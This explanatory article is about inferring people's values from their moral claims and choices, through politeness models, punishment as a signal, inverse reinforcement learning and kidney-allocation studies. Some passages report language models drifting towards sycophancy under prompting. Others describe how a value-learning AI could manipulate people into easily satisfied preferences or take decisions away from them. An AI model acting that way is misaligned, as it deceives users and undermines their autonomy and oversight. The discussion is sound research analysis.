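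The weights are less certain than the overall fit. When the model leaves out concern for image, the same choices by participants who gave Ann both goals yield a kindness weight of 0.46 instead of 0.11. So an investigator who omits one motive will attribute its effects to another, and may conclude that a speaker is kind when the speaker is mostly protecting their reputation. Participants were also predicting what a fictional Ann would say, and the researchers estimated one set of weights for each goal, not for each person.

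Habit could also be mistaken for tact. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a model in which speakers weigh what a remark achieves against what their community expects. Under Yoon and colleagues' formula, someone who says "it wasn't great" because everyone around them talks that way could look like someone carefully sparing a friend's feelings.

Moral claims would be harder to analyse than remarks about poems because nobody can tell an investigator what the speaker at the public meeting really thinks. The speaker may also want different listeners, such as a drinker's widow, a surgeon and a local journalist, to draw different conclusions.

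### The same formula applied to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted this formula to language models' choices. Their results describe trade-offs in the models' own output and can't show what a human speaker wanted.

The researchers gave similar scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that have since been replaced by newer ones. Without instructions about goals, models that reasoned before answering projected a more informative mix than those that did not, and their *φ* was about 0.2 higher. When the researchers told the models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, *φ* and the weight on information fell, while the weight on image rose. Murthy and colleagues had expected *sycophancy*, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth, to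 produce this pattern.

Such instructions changed the models' choices much more than people's. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, warn that simple prompts can easily shift these trade-offs. An AI system that used a language model to imitate a kind or blunt person's speech might well exaggerate the kindness or bluntness.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and differences between Qwen and Llama persisted whichever feedback they received. Zhao finds in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models with at least 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reproduce key effects from research on human politeness. But a model may choose polite words as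 people do and still be unable to infer why a particular person chose theirs.

### Condemnation as a signal

Someone who says that drinkers should wait may hope to look good to listeners. Listeners have reason to think well of the speaker only if people who condemn irresponsibility tend to be more responsible themselves. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) worked out when people who pay to punish selfishness that did not harm them would tend to be more trustworthy.

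Their model has a Signaller, who may punish, and a Chooser, who decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy and some would exploit a partner, but the Chooser can't see which. On balance, punishing leaves some Signallers slightly worse off and others much worse off. Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy people will usually lose less by punishing, because the victim may later reward them and they tend to have more allies to protect them against retaliation.

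Let *b* be the expected benefit of accepting a random Signaller, which is the chance that they are trustworthy times what the Chooser would gain. Let *c* be the expected loss, which is the chance that they are exploitative times what the Chooser would lose. If Signallers punish only when it is cheap, a Chooser gains by accepting a punisher when

(chance that punishing is cheap for a trustworthy person) / (chance that it is cheap for an exploitative person) > *c* / *b*

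If the expected loss is twice the expected benefit, accepting a stranger at random leads to a loss on average, but accepting a punisher leads to a gain if trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as exploitative people to lose little by punishing. Punishment can be an honest signal of trustworthiness even when the punisher acts for selfish reasons.

Jordan and colleagues tested the model with about 1,200 pairs of online participants. In the first stage, a Signaller could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person, share money themselves, or do both in separate games. In the second stage, a Chooser who knew what the Signaller had done decided how much money to send the Signaller. The researchers tripled that money, and the Signaller decided how much to return. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between Signallers who punished or helped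 and those who did not.

| What the Signaller did | Extra share that Choosers sent | Extra share that Signallers returned |
|---|---|---|
| Punished, with no chance to help | 16 | 8 |
| Punished, with a chance to help | 4 | −0.3 |
| Helped, with no chance to punish | 39 | 25 |
| Helped, with a chance to punish | 37 | 22 |

When punishing was the only available signal, punishers were more trustworthy. When Signallers could also help, punishing no longer predicted how much they would return, but Choosers still trusted punishers slightly more. Fewer Signallers punished when they could also help (30%, compared with 41%), which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some punished to look trustworthy. Those who had just given money away may instead have felt that they had already done their part.

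*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that participants invested more in both punishing and helping when another person would see it, though the audience had a larger effect on helping. Observers also had a stronger preference for helpers than for punishers. The paper describes punishment as the more ambiguous signal, which makes sense because spite can lead someone to punish but seldom to help.

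Punishing in these games costs money, whereas saying that drinkers should wait may cost nothing. Talk still seems to work as a signal. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and other colleagues found that condemning bad behaviour made a person seem morally good, even more so than saying directly that they behaved well. Even an irresponsible person therefore has a reason to condemn irresponsibility. The risk of exposure may keep the signal partly honest, since people in the same experiments judged hypocrites especially harshly.

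A speaker can also signal trustworthiness by refusing to calculate. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, found that people more often cooperated without weighing the costs when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so both seemed and were more trustworthy. A speaker who insists on fairness and refuses to look at the survival figures could be making a similar display. But the effect may not extend to harsh claims. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found no such benefit for people who punished without checking what it would cost them.

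### Grandstanding

*Moral grandstanding* is philosophers' term for using moral talk to gain status. In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how strongly people are drawn to it. Their questionnaire covers two ways of seeking status: winning admiration for one's moral views, and using those views to shame or defeat opponents. They ran six studies in the United States, including two undergraduate samples and a YouGov sample of 2,000 people matched to the national population.

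People with higher scores also had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their lives. This supports the idea that people differ in how much status they seek through moral talk. But the questionnaire relies on self-report, which is weak evidence about this kind of motive, and the studies did not link particular moral claims to status seeking. A high scorer who says that drinkers should wait may be grandstanding, sincere, or both.

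Experiments that vary the audience would give better evidence about a single claim. Researchers could ask some people for their view of the transplant list in private and others in front of a group that prizes personal responsibility. If those in front of the group were more likely to put drinkers last, some might be seeking status, but others might fear a quarrel or take the group's view as evidence.

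### How observers misread motives

People constantly judge each other's motives, which affects how they judge the act. They tend to be lenient about a lie told to spare someone's feelings and critical of a good deed done for gain. In experiments on "tainted altruism", observers sometimes rate a person who helped in order to win praise as morally worse than one who did not help at all. Judging motives is useful because motives help predict behaviour. A listener who learns that the speaker's sister needs a kidney might reasonably expect the speaker to lose interest in transplant policy once the sister has one, though whether the motive discredits the claim is a separate question.

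Observers take some account of what a person stands to gain. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants choosing a partner for a trust game were more willing to pick someone who had punished on another person's behalf than someone who had punished as the victim. People who compensated the victim were even more popular, and 82% of participants preferred them when the decision was on behalf of someone else.

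People can miss how incentives change the meaning of an act. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that people contributed less to others after being punished by third parties who were paid to do it. They argue that payment obscures what punishment would otherwise communicate about the punisher's motives. Groups did not anticipate this effect and chose to reward severe punishment, which left them worse off. If online audiences reward condemnation with attention, they may make it harder to tell who is sincere.

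The errors are more systematic when the speaker is an opponent. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People attributed their own side's part in the conflict more to love for their group than to hatred of the other, and the other side's part more to hatred. At least one of the two descriptions of each group must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which, because people may flatter their own side as well as slander their opponents.

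This is a problem when training an AI system on human judgments about why people make moral claims. If most of the labellers oppose giving drinkers lower priority, they may attribute supporters' remarks to cruelty, while supporters might attribute the same remarks to concern for other patients. Recruiting labellers from both sides would expose the disagreement, but averaging their answers would not necessarily give the right answer.

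Waytz and colleagues also found that the bias shrank when they offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately, so at least part of it seems to come from a lack of effort or willingness. This remedy would be hard to apply to individual moral claims, because whoever pays for accurate answers must already know the speaker's motive.

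## Why claims and behaviour alone do not settle what a person values

Nobody can look up a speaker's motive, but an investigator can compare possible explanations by how well each predicts what the speaker says next. *Bayes' rule* turns this comparison into arithmetic. For an explanation *h* and a new observation *e*,

new probability of *h* = (old probability of *h* × likelihood of *e* given *h*) / total

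The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing *e* if *h* is the true explanation. The total is the sum of the same product for every explanation on the list, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

### Working back from a claim

Suppose an investigator has three explanations for a speaker's claim that heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney, and assumes that only one is correct. The investigator starts with a 50% probability that the speaker is relying on a belief about survival, 30% that the speaker is relying on a view about what drinkers deserve, and 20% that the speaker wants to look responsible. The speaker then sees figures showing that drinkers survive as long as other patients, but stands by the claim. Later the speaker repeats it in an anonymous survey. The numbers in the table are invented.

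| | Belief about survival | View about desert | Wish to look responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Likelihood of keeping the claim after the figures | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the figures | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| Likelihood of repeating the claim anonymously | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the survey | 15% | 73% | 12% |

For the first update, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. They add up to 0.41, and 0.05 / 0.41 is about 12%.

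The starting probabilities have little effect on which explanation comes out most probable. An investigator who gave each explanation a third would finish with 9% for survival, 73% for desert and 18% for looking responsible. The result depends mostly on the likelihoods, and changing just one of them can change which explanation is most probable. Suppose the investigator expects people who believe that drinkers do worse to distrust any figures that contradict them, and so raises the likelihood of that reaction from 0.1 to 0.7. With the original starting probabilities, the same two observations now give 56% for survival, 38% for desert and 6% for looking responsible.

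The higher number could well be right. Oedingen and colleagues point out that most allocation policies require at least six months without drinking or smoking before a liver or lung transplant. Someone told that drinkers survive equally well could reply that the figures cover only those who managed to stop. They might say the same about kidneys and reasonably go on believing that drinkers who had not stopped would do worse.

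The investigator's list also leaves out disgust, which would probably produce the same two responses as a view about desert. If both explanations make those responses equally likely, repeating the two tests can never change the odds between them. This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one explanation. A different test might distinguish them, such as asking about a drinker whose kidneys failed because of an inherited disease.

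The investigator still needs to estimate how likely a person's claims and behaviour would be under each possible explanation. An experiment that introduces a cause can show how often it changes people's verdicts, but not whether those people would count it among their values. Without such an experiment, the investigator needs a theory of how people's values and beliefs shape what they say, including how readily they accept new figures and how differently they speak in private.

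### Inferring a reward from choices

Machine learning researchers have made theories of this kind explicit. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program takes a record of someone's choices and searches for a *reward function* that would make sense of them. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method with a similar one from economics. Both assume that people try to maximise their expected reward, given their beliefs, and that random disturbances make their choices look partly unpredictable. A common formula for the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is

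*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *σ*) / sum of exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′) / *σ*) over all available actions *a*′

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing *a*, with later rewards counting for less. The number *σ* sets how random the choices are. As *σ* approaches 0, the person always picks the best action. Yoon and colleagues' formula for polite speech has the same form.

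The method can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. If drivers like the route, a wrong guess about their reasons does little harm. But a wrong guess about why someone puts drinkers last could lead to the wrong answer as soon as the survival figures change.

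Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't fully determine which reward they are pursuing. One source of ambiguity is *potentials*, which are bonuses a person gets for reaching a state and loses on leaving it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour cannot reveal whether the reward includes such bonuses, however rich the data. Suppose one transplant coordinator gets 10 points of reward for a completed transplant and none for finding a matching kidney. Another gets 4 points for finding a match and 6 more for the transplant, but loses the 4 if the operation falls through. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, both end up with 10 points after a transplant and 0 without one, and they make the same choices at every step. Those choices can't show whether a coordinator cares about finding matches for its own sake.

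The same choice can also reflect different values depending on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but an observer who sees only the choice can't tell.

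De Font-Reaulx also argues that a utility function leaves out *why* a person values something. He proposes to write the value *V* of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over the other outcomes *x*

The term *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much the person believes *o* would add to the value they expect from *x*. Let *o* be a rule that puts drinkers last, and let *x* be a kidney that works for ten years. Suppose speakers value such a kidney at 10 points and one that fails sooner at 0. If a speaker thinks the rule raises the chance of *x* from 50% to 70%, its impact is 7 − 5 = 2, and *V*(*o*) is also 2 if they don't care about the rule for its own sake. Another speaker may expect no effect on survival but value the rule at 2 points because they think drinkers deserve lower priority. A utility function would assign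 the rule a value of 2 for both speakers, but new survival figures could lower the first speaker's value to 0 without changing the second's.

De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI system that represented these links could infer values a person had never shown in their behaviour. People do this when they assume a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. But the inference works only if the person connects means and ends sensibly, which is again an assumption about how they think.

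### When the assumed theory is wrong

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly how much these methods depend on their assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers what happens when people don't decide in the way the model assumes. The method still has a well-defined reward to find, but it may not be the person's own. So a clear answer isn't evidence that the assumption was right.

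*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning how to get what they want. If a researcher assumes only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero with practice, the person's behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. For example, a speaker who always puts the non-drinker first would reveal that preference, but not how many years of life they would give up for it. The paper gets guarantees about the whole reward by assuming noisy choices of the kind in the formula above. It also notes that a person would need a perfect estimate of every action's value to follow that formula exactly, which is a demanding assumption.

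Speakers may also choose their moral claims with an audience's response in mind. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover a player's reward exactly from only one fixed pair of strategies, so its goal is to find a reward that would produce roughly the same strategic behaviour. A reward of this kind, inferred from a speaker's moral claims, might predict what the speaker will tell a similar audience without being what the speaker cares about.

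*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similarly cautious approach to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. Behaviour only partly reveals those beliefs, so the paper examines which actions remain possible in a new situation. A system using this approach on the transplant claim could report that the speaker might keep or drop it once the figures changed. This is less satisfying than a single prediction, but it would accurately reflect a record in which survival and fault had always gone together.

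### Any reward can fit any behaviour

All of these methods assume something about how well people pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They divided a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner is everything that turns the reward into action, including reasoning, habits and biases. The person's *policy* *π* is what they would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the policy if

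*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation could not help. They proved that for any policy *π* and any reward *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = *π*. For the proof, they let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward it receives.

Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, and an AI system that acted on a guess could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by *regret*, the gap between the best result possible under a reward and the result the system gets. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward the observer can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

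The paper's theorem is about actions in a formal environment, so applying it to moral speech extends it. The extension treats a claim as an action, and the question, the audience and the earlier conversation as the situation. The proof carries over because it doesn't depend on the kind of action. But this treatment ignores what the words mean, so "people should answer for their choices" counts only as something the speaker says under certain conditions. A listener who takes the sentence as a report of the speaker's values is relying on a sensible assumption about the planner, that people usually mean what they say.

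Suppose the speaker puts drinkers last if drinking destroyed their kidneys, but treats them like anyone else if an inherited disease did. Each row of the table fits everything the speaker says.

| Reward | Planner | What the speaker would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Competent | Wants people to answer for their choices, and makes claims that serve this aim |
| The opposite of desert | Perverse | Wants people who are at fault to come first, and reliably makes claims that defeat this aim |
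| Zero for everything | Indifferent | Wants nothing, and merely reacts to each question |
| 1 for whatever the speaker in fact says, 0 for anything else | Greedy | Values each remark for its own sake |
| −1 for whatever the speaker in fact says, 0 for anything else | Anti-greedy | Hates each remark, and always says what they hate most |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three rows *degenerate* pairs. The perverse planner, −*p*, treats any reward as the competent planner *p* would treat its opposite. The two minus signs cancel:

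(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

If researchers asked this speaker about a hundred more patients, or asked directly whether people at fault should come first, every row would predict the same answers. Watching the speaker in more environments wouldn't help either, because the policy already covers every environment. For rational people, watching them in enough different environments can remove some other ambiguities.

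### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

The perverse speaker is an absurd explanation, and scientists usually exclude such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Building any of the degenerate pairs from the policy takes only a few more symbols, for instance to add a reward of zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be, in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

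Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the planner and reward pair people would find reasonable is probably much more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay, but not which part of the price is a mistake. A reasonable pair would need that information for every product and every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about complexity as a conjecture, supported partly by the fact that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour.

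The conjecture may be wrong. If human brains contain something like goals and something like planning, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include both. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy. Showing that human biases are complicated doesn't settle the matter, because human behaviour is complicated too.

Even so, simplicity would barely count against the perverse speaker. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs add 2 bits, the competent speaker starts out only four times as probable as the perverse one, and no observation of behaviour can increase that ratio. A different programming language could even make the perverse speaker more probable.

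In physics, a "law" that simply listed everything that ever happens would fit all the facts, but unlike a real law, it wouldn't predict the result of an experiment that nobody ran. The pairs can't be told apart this way, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every possible experiment, and the pairs all predict the same behaviour.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but modelling a speaker who has no values and only reacts takes no longer than running the policy itself. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the degenerate pairs in the table, but using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could get around the requirement.

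### Shared judgments about error

People routinely infer each other's values and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

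Almost everyone would reject the idea that the speaker is perverse or has no values, and an AI system that learned from human judgments could do the same. But people agree much less about realistic cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

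For the transplant list, most people would call misreading a survival table an error, but fewer would agree that blaming someone for an addiction is one. Participants in Oedingen and colleagues' discussion groups felt that counting drinking or smoking against patients was discriminatory because addiction is an illness, but they also worried that a patient who was not at fault might miss out on an organ. A system that adopted the majority's view of what counts as an error would be assuming that the majority is right.

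### Looking inside the process

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and evidence about how they decided might distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins.

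Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a card game. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to find out which. A program written to win money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance was above half, while one written to seduce Bob would estimate that chance from his behaviour and call if it was below half.

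In the same way, researchers might discover that one speaker's brain uses expected survival to reach a verdict about drinkers, while another's registers disgust and ignores survival. Such evidence would count against the indifferent planner, and against rewards an observer had made up to match the behaviour. But the researchers would need to know what each part of the process represents. Even in a program, a variable called "cards" might represent something else, and brains have no labels. The philosopher June Ku has proposed criteria for reading values from a brain.

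Evidence about the process behind a claim also can't establish whether a reaction is part of a person's values. If a scan showed that disgust produced the claim about drinkers, some observers would say the disgust expresses what the speaker values, and others would say it interferes with those values.

### Changing one cause at a time

Researchers can find the causes of a claim without deciding which of those causes are errors. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* describes a survey in which doctors had to consider pairs of patients who could not both have priority. The cases combined responsibility and prognosis in different ways.

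| Case | Patient whose behaviour played a part | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | Good prognosis if they stay sober | Genetic condition, good prognosis |
| Injury | Poor prognosis, because they are likely to harm themselves again | Unlikely accident, good prognosis |
| Emphysema | Unclear prognosis: in good health but still smokes | Genetic condition, poor prognosis |

A doctor who favours the other patient in the injury case could be thinking about responsibility, prognosis or both. In the cirrhosis case, the same preference points to responsibility if the doctor believes the drinker will stay sober. A doctor who doubts that may still be thinking about prognosis, just as many people who heard about Julie and Mark doubted that the act was harmless.

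Varying these two factors doesn't always explain a judgment. *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* says the jurors were reluctant to give hearts to drug users because they believed such patients were less worthy, but the reluctance could reflect disgust, disapproval of breaking the law or a general dislike of drug users.

Such experiments can distinguish concern for survival from concern for fault and provide better likelihoods for the calculation at the start of this section. But they can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the policy already includes how the person would respond to every possible experiment.

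In an older study, Ubel and colleagues found that people who had never smoked discriminated most against patients with unhealthy habits, while current smokers discriminated least. The smokers may have been making excuses for themselves, or the people who had never smoked may have lacked sympathy for a temptation they hadn't felt. Researchers could remind a random half of the participants of their own habits and see whose allocations changed, but they would still need to decide whether the reminder had distorted people's judgments or corrected them.

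### Choosing what counts as an error

An AI system that infers values needs to start with some normative assumptions. One modest assumption is that false beliefs are errors and not part of a person's values. A system that assumed this could conclude that a speaker who relies on outdated survival figures doesn't really want drinkers to wait. But this assumption still leaves hard cases. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke.

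A system could also assume that a claim doesn't express a person's values if they would drop it in private. This would rule out claims made only to look responsible, but it would also rule out claims by someone who is careless or spiteful when anonymous and takes more care to be fair when others are listening. The assumption treats the private answer as the real one, and the person might disagree.

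The choice of assumptions matters more when a system can influence the people it learns from. Suppose an AI assistant shows the speaker one sad story after another about drinkers until the speaker says that drinkers should come first. The new behaviour could mean that the speaker still reasons well but now has different values, or that the speaker's values are the same and the assistant has overridden their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a system that gave even a small probability to the first interpretation might gain by manipulating people into having preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

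Treating people as irrational creates a different danger. A system that believes it knows what someone values, and that the person pursues it badly, can expect better results from taking the decision away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer the rest, but they warn that a mistaken model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. In studies of real moral choices, researchers usually make the most important assumption before collecting any data, when they choose a formula for how people decide.

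## What repeated moral choices reveal: the kidney allocation studies

Under the linear formula described earlier, a person always chooses the kidney patient with the higher total score. Real people are less consistent, so researchers often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. It gives the natural logarithm of the odds that a person chooses patient A over patient B:

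ln [probability of A / probability of B] = sum of *β* × (A's value − B's value) over all features

Here *β* is the weight the person gives to each feature. Researchers look for the weights that make the person's choices most probable. These *revealed weights* are estimates of each feature's importance based on what the person chose rather than what the person reports.

Suppose a speaker who puts drinkers last has the invented weights in this table.

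| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 | 15 | 10 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Drinks per day | −0.40 | 3 | 0 | −0.40 × 3 = −1.2 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.15 | 6 | 4 | 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 |

The contributions add up to −0.4. The odds of choosing A are e^−0.4, or about 0.67 to 1, which is a probability of about 40%. For this speaker, one drink a day offsets four years of life. If A had two drinks a day instead of three, the sum would be 0 and the probability of choosing A would be 50%.

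If we multiply all three weights by five, the speaker still treats one drink as equal to four years, but the sum becomes −2 and the probability of choosing A falls to 12%. The ratios between the weights describe the speaker's priorities, while the overall size of the weights depends on how consistently the speaker answers. Someone with small weights could hardly care which patient gets the kidney, or could care a lot but click carelessly.

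### Showing people the same patients again

In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same two patients at different times. Their two studies had only 15 and 40 participants, who changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10 to 18% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the whole group's answers may have been less stable than the results suggest.

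Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about two days apart on average. In each one, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients when only one kidney was available. The profiles gave eight features:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the patient would gain
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- hours per week the patient could work afterwards
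- years on the waiting list
- chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

For most pairs, the researchers drew each patient's features independently at random. Drinkers therefore sometimes stood to gain more years of life than non-drinkers, so a model can separate the weight participants gave to survival from the weight they gave to drinking.

Six pairs came up twice in every session, so participants who finished all five sessions judged each pair ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and the positions of the two patients to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The other pairs had more even trade-offs. In one of them, patient A did not drink and had committed no serious crimes, but was obese and had no children. Patient B was of normal weight and had three children, but had one drink a day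 and had committed two serious crimes. The other four features were equal.

The researchers measured how often each person repeated themselves:

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times the person saw the pair)

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would have a response stability of 0.8, and the other 20% of their answers would count as changes. On average, people changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

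Someone who tossed a coin at each of six to ten showings would give the less common answer about 34 to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because one answer usually gets ahead by luck. The upper figure therefore means that, on the least stable pair, participants were more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. But none of the patients in the six repeated pairs had more than one drink a day, so the figures don't show how firmly participants hold their views about heavy drinkers.

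People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, with difficulty measured by how close the Bradley-Terry sum was to 0. They were also less consistent if they used many features, and slightly less consistent if they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, because they are associated with how people deliberate. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this, because constant noise around constant weights would also produce more changes on harder pairs. In the worked example, a speaker whose weights never changed would choose A 40% of the time on the harder pair, where the sum was −0.4, and 12% of the time on the easier pair, where it was −2.

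### Whether the weights changed too

To find out whether people's priorities had shifted, the researchers estimated a separate set of weights for each person in each session. They then used the weights from two sessions to predict the same person's choices in 10,000 random pairs, and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

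If the two sets of predictions agreed on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of a person who never changed would still sometimes disagree. But such errors have no obvious reason to grow with the time between sessions, so the decline is better evidence of real change than any single disagreement. The change was small, but the study lasted at most two weeks, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

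They divided participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Weights | People | How they used the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few, and relied more on their most important one over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Spread importance more widely at first, then also relied more on their most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many, with little change |
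| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most, and kept changing how much each one counted |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the sample median, so about half of the participants would count as unstable on each measure however consistent people were overall. Most people fell on the same side of both medians. We should expect some of this overlap, because when someone answers erratically, their weights are hard to estimate and seem to change from session to session.

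A model could predict some groups' choices much better than others'. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers, using a more flexible version of the Bradley-Terry model, and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the doubly unstable group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as the person made more choices, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

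Some of that error is unavoidable. If a person chooses A eight times out of ten when they see the same pair, even the best model will be wrong twice. A model could reach that limit and still look much worse than a model of someone more consistent.

The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. The gap between the doubly stable and doubly unstable groups was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group than the models trained on one person at a time. So the smaller gap doesn't show that pooling people's answers helps with unstable participants.

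### What people said had mattered

After the fifth session, participants scored how strongly each feature had influenced their choices. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's importance in the models of that person's choices. They measured importance with *Shapley values*, which divide a model's predictions among its input features.

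The scores matched revealed importance least well in the two groups with stable answers. These people's choices depended on few features, but they reported that several others had mattered too.

This finding is not very secure. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no significant difference when they compared ranks or counted which features people mentioned in their own words. The scoring scale may also have created some of the mismatch. It ran from −3 to 3, so participants could rate one feature as at most three times as important as another, unless they gave the lesser one a zero. Someone who relied almost entirely on years of life and occasionally considered three other features might reasonably score them 3, 1, 1 and 1. The researchers converted scores to shares, so years of life would get only 50%.

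People's scores can be accurate even when they differ from the revealed weights, because someone can rely on a feature that has little effect on most of their choices. In the earlier interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant compared years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Among randomly drawn patients the years are often far apart, so dependants would get a low revealed weight even though the participant would be right to name them as a reason.

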